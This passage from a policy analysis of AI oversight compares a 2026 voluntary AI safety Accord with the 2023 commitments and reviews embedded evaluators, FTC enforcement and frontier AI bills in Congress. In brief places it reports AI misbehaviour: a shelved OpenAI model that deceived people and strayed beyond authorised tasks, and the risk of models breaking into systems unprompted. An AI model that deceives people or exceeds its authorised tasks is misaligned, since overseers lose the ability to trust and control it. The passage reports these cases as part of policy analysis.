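The Accord is more precise than the 2023 commitments about who inside a company is responsible for safety. This focus was sensible, because Stelling and colleagues had found that companies' safety frameworks were furthest behind best practice on governance. The Accord also covers models during training and names the danger that a model might break into other systems without anyone asking it to.

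The Accord covers most other subjects more vaguely than the 2023 commitments, or not at all. In 2023 companies promised to publish a report on each significant new model, protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who found problems, and test for specific dangers such as self-replication. None of these promises is among the Accord's four layers. On a plain reading, the 2023 commitments still apply, so the Accord adds to them, but a company that followed only the Accord could do less than it promised in 2023.

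The signatories suit the subject better than those of the 2023 commitments, which also included businesses that mainly built products on other companies' models. All six companies that signed this time train advanced models, although Nvidia is better known for its chips. They include xAI, which did not sign in 2023. Microsoft and Amazon signed then but are missing now, although Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the event, according to Hindustan Times.

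Outsiders will find the Accord harder to check than the 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues could score those commitments because companies had published at least some evidence and had explicitly promised to publish reports on their models. Under the Accord, the public may learn that an auditor exists without learning what the auditor found. However, an auditor with good access could discover far more than Wang and colleagues did from public documents, which could give directors a much better view of their company's safety work.

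### Dates for the first steps

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the Super Intelligence Force, Trump's task force on AI, met the signatories. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, gives the dates from the White House statement:

| Deadline | What each company should have by then |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | An in-house safety team, an outside auditor, and a public roadmap with dates for its technical controls |
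| 31 January 2027 | Minimum standards for the controls and, if the company can arrange it, a compliance review by independent directors |

The statement lists SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, in place of xAI. The commitments remain voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

These dates make compliance with the Accord easier to check, because a company that has announced no roadmap by New Year's Day has missed a deadline. The commitment to a board review is weaker than the others because the companies only "will aim to" have the committee meet, according to the White House statement in CNA (2026). A company that tried and failed would still have kept its word.

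The timetable also lets a company hire its auditor on 31 December, adopt its minimum standards on 31 January and hold its board review the same day. Its directors would then be judging standards that had just taken effect, probably without a finished audit. The Super Intelligence Force's 120 days run out around 1 February, so it will have to advise on whether self-policing works before there is much evidence.

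Competition law is another practical obstacle. The signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that this could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development. OpenAI had asked for legal certainty on this point in June, and only Congress can provide much of it.

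### Evaluators with desks inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have both gone beyond the Accord by letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff members access similar to that of its own employees. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

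| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Four organisations |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Who publishes | METR, and Anthropic cannot veto its reports | Each organisation, independently |
| What the company can change | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

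An evaluator who can choose what to examine may find problems that nobody thought to put in a contract. In that respect, METR's arrangement with Anthropic looks stronger than one with an agreed scope, though OpenAI has let in more organisations. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish.

The right to redact matters most when the company and the evaluator disagree about what is confidential. Some redactions are reasonable, because describing an unfixed weakness might help an attacker, but a company could give the same reason for hiding an embarrassing finding. OpenAI can only request a delay, but an evaluator that hopes to keep its access may find the request hard to refuse. British government testers have the same difficulty.

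Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. The daily work may be similar, but bank examiners can draw on a regulator's legal powers, and a bank cannot remove them. Nothing comparable prevents Anthropic from ending its arrangement with METR.

METR's work at both companies could help it notice when one falls behind the other, as INPO's inspectors do with nuclear plants. The companies' use of the same evaluator also shows how few organisations can do this work. The Accord accepts "an independent external auditor or evaluator", so agreements like these might count towards the third layer. Both companies signed their agreements before officials set the December deadline, so neither signed only to meet it.

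OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, shortly before it signed the Accord. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that it deceived people more and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. Giving up a planned release is better evidence of restraint than a promise, but OpenAI's loss was limited because it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI also based the decision on its own standards, which it can change.

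### When a broken promise counts as deception

A company can face legal action for breaking a pledge even if the pledge itself carries no penalty. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive business practices, and has long used it against companies that broke their published privacy policies. Under the FTC's usual test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people who act reasonably and concerns something that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

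If a developer announced that an independent auditor had found its controls effective when the auditor had reported serious failures, the FTC would probably have a good case, because a hospital choosing an AI model might rely on that statement. A claim to have "robust" controls would be much harder to challenge, because nobody can say exactly what would make it false. The December dates also help, because a statement that a company hired an auditor by a certain day is either true or false.

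Enforcement can be slow. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It usually obtains an order requiring the company to change its conduct, and can then seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted a privacy order in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it. AI companies could release many generations of models in seven years.

In October Crowell & Moring listed the FTC among the bodies investigating alleged harms from AI more and more aggressively. The FTC can close an investigation without accusing anyone. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force and attended the meeting that set the December dates. He therefore knows what the companies promised, but he has a political interest in showing that the Accord works. State attorneys general don't share that interest, and California's has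 already sued OpenAI, partly over its public statements about safety.

Investors could become another check. Basu reported that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a stock market listing warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Securities law punishes companies that mislead investors about important matters, so a listed company would have to be careful about claiming that its safety controls work.

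### The main bills in Congress

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. The draft covers jobs, cybersecurity and research as well as frontier models. In July Obernolte put forward a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which focuses on catastrophic risk. In the Senate, John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, have negotiated with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a third proposal.

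The table relies on Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026), the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and Reuters.

| | Great American AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act | Senate proposal, as of September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Three tiers of frontier developer, by revenue and AI spending | AI developers, with details still under negotiation |
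| Main duties | Publish a risk framework, report incidents, have compliance independently verified | The same, with a judgment for the biggest companies on whether their safeguards are good enough | Take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and prove it on request |
| Who oversees them | CAISI sets standards and oversees auditors | The Commerce Department, the US attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in | The commerce secretary, with government auditors; federal courts if officials want to block a model |
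| Role of the states | No enforcement of state laws on model development for three years | State attorneys general can sue under the federal act | No enforcement of state laws on certain AI risks |

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, has focused on giving officials access to models before release. Under his first bill, developers would have to give the National Security Agency their model weights and operating details at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). Executive Order 14409 lets developers choose whether to give access at all. Warner later introduced a second bill with Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, which PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026) names as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. It would create an AI Safety Board and extend the period of access to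 45 days. This would more than double the time testers have, but would also cost developers more if they had to hold back a finished model.

Two other proposals concern a "kill switch", a way to shut a model down. A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Senator John Kennedy's proposal would require a switch but leave the company in control of it. That would help in an accident the company wanted to stop, but much less if the company thought officials were overreacting.

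### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The FRONTIER Act is the most developed of these bills, and it would turn several parts of the Accord into law. It applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same threshold as California's SB 53, and increases the duties with a company's size:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
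- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it did.
- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also retain a licensed assessor, which reports at least every six months.

The top-tier assessor would close the gap left by the words "as intended" in the Accord. The assessor would judge whether a company's framework and safeguards are adequate, whereas an annual auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework. The assessor would send its report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, so the company could not soften it first. The company would have to publish a redacted version within 30 days, and officials could challenge excessive redactions.

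The definition of "adequate" is more debatable. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) also uses this standard. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. Most regulators of dangerous technology would not accept a 1% chance of such a disaster, and the people harmed might not be those who benefit. The commerce officials who write the detailed rules could demand more caution, but the bill does not require them to.

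The FRONTIER Act is stricter than SB 53 on incident reporting, because developers would have to report loss of control or stolen model weights even if nobody was hurt. It would therefore probably have covered the break-in at Hugging Face.

The penalties are also higher than California's. Both have a maximum of $1 million per violation, but under the FRONTIER Act each day counts as a new violation. In the earlier example of the decision rule, outside tests cost a company $20 million a year. If the government were certain to catch a breach, 20 days of maximum fines would equal that cost. If the chance were 10%, it would take 200 days. Warner's first bill sets a minimum fine of $100,000 a day, which might not deter a company whose new model earned $10 million a day.

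The commerce secretary could also issue an emergency order to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would have to explain the decision in writing and state what would end the order. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic did not explain the department's decision.

The bill lets officials raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but its section on updating them does not allow lowering them. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

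### Objections from both sides

The objection that rules favour large companies came up in Illinois. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, told legislators that compulsory audits would force start-ups to spend scarce money on lawyers. But Shaw Local reports that the bill covers only developers with revenue above $500 million, so it would not apply to most of his members.

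Kudon's concern has more force under the FRONTIER Act, because a company could enter the middle tier with revenue of about $17 million a year. A $2 million audit would take about 12% of that revenue, compared with 0.02% for a company with revenue of $10 billion. However, the smaller company would also have to be spending over $300 million a year on AI, and the audit would add less than 1% to that. Such a company would be a well-funded challenger to the largest developers, and the audit would be unlikely to put it out of business, though its investors might object.

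Large companies may gain more of an advantage over small developers by influencing the rules Congress writes than by being better able to afford the cost of compliance. OpenAI published a full framework while lawmakers were still drafting theirs, and small developers rarely have the staff to do that. Licensed assessors could also become too close to the companies that hire them. The FRONTIER Act protects an assessor from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, unless it committed wilful misconduct, so a careless assessor would mainly risk losing its licence.

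Safety campaigners think Congress may settle for too little. In a letter to senators on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and groups including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked for standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the Great American AI Act did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

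Warner thought the Senate proposal relied too much on reports made after something had gone wrong. The criticism applies to its incident reporting but seems less fair to its use of government auditors, who could test a product before it caused harm.

Some Republicans oppose new rules on principle. In Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'*, Representative Roger Williams said the government should start by letting private companies compete and grow. Opponents of regulation also argue that it would help China. The draft Great American AI Act was a compromise meant to attract both parties, but it lost support in both. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, worried that it did not protect innovation enough and wanted it to override more state laws. The House Democrats' commission on AI refused to support the draft in its existing form.

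### Prospects after the midterm elections

Congress did not act before the elections. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce their proposal the following week. Six days later, Kennedy said that passing an AI bill would be "impossible" before the midterms, and probably also between the elections and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*). Senators then left to campaign without advancing a broad AI package.

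Democrats will control both houses from January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will expire and have to be reintroduced. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is well placed to return as its chair. She published a plan in October, described in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Under the plan, NIST would write safety standards for models that could cause catastrophic harm, and independent auditors would check that developers met them before release. Cantwell would also set up a direct line to China for AI emergencies, modelled on the Cold War "red phone".

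Trump may veto a bill like this. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, which means 290 votes in the House if every member votes. Democrats won at least 259 House seats, so they would need up to 31 Republican votes there, and some in the Senate too.

A trade over state laws may be easier. The administration and many developers want Congress to override state rules, and Democrats want binding federal ones. Either side could block a bill that gave it nothing, so a law that overrides state rules and sets binding federal ones might be the only kind that can pass before 2029. Safety groups would judge its federal duties against the state laws it replaced, and California is already considering 48-hour incident reports and an emergency shutdown power.
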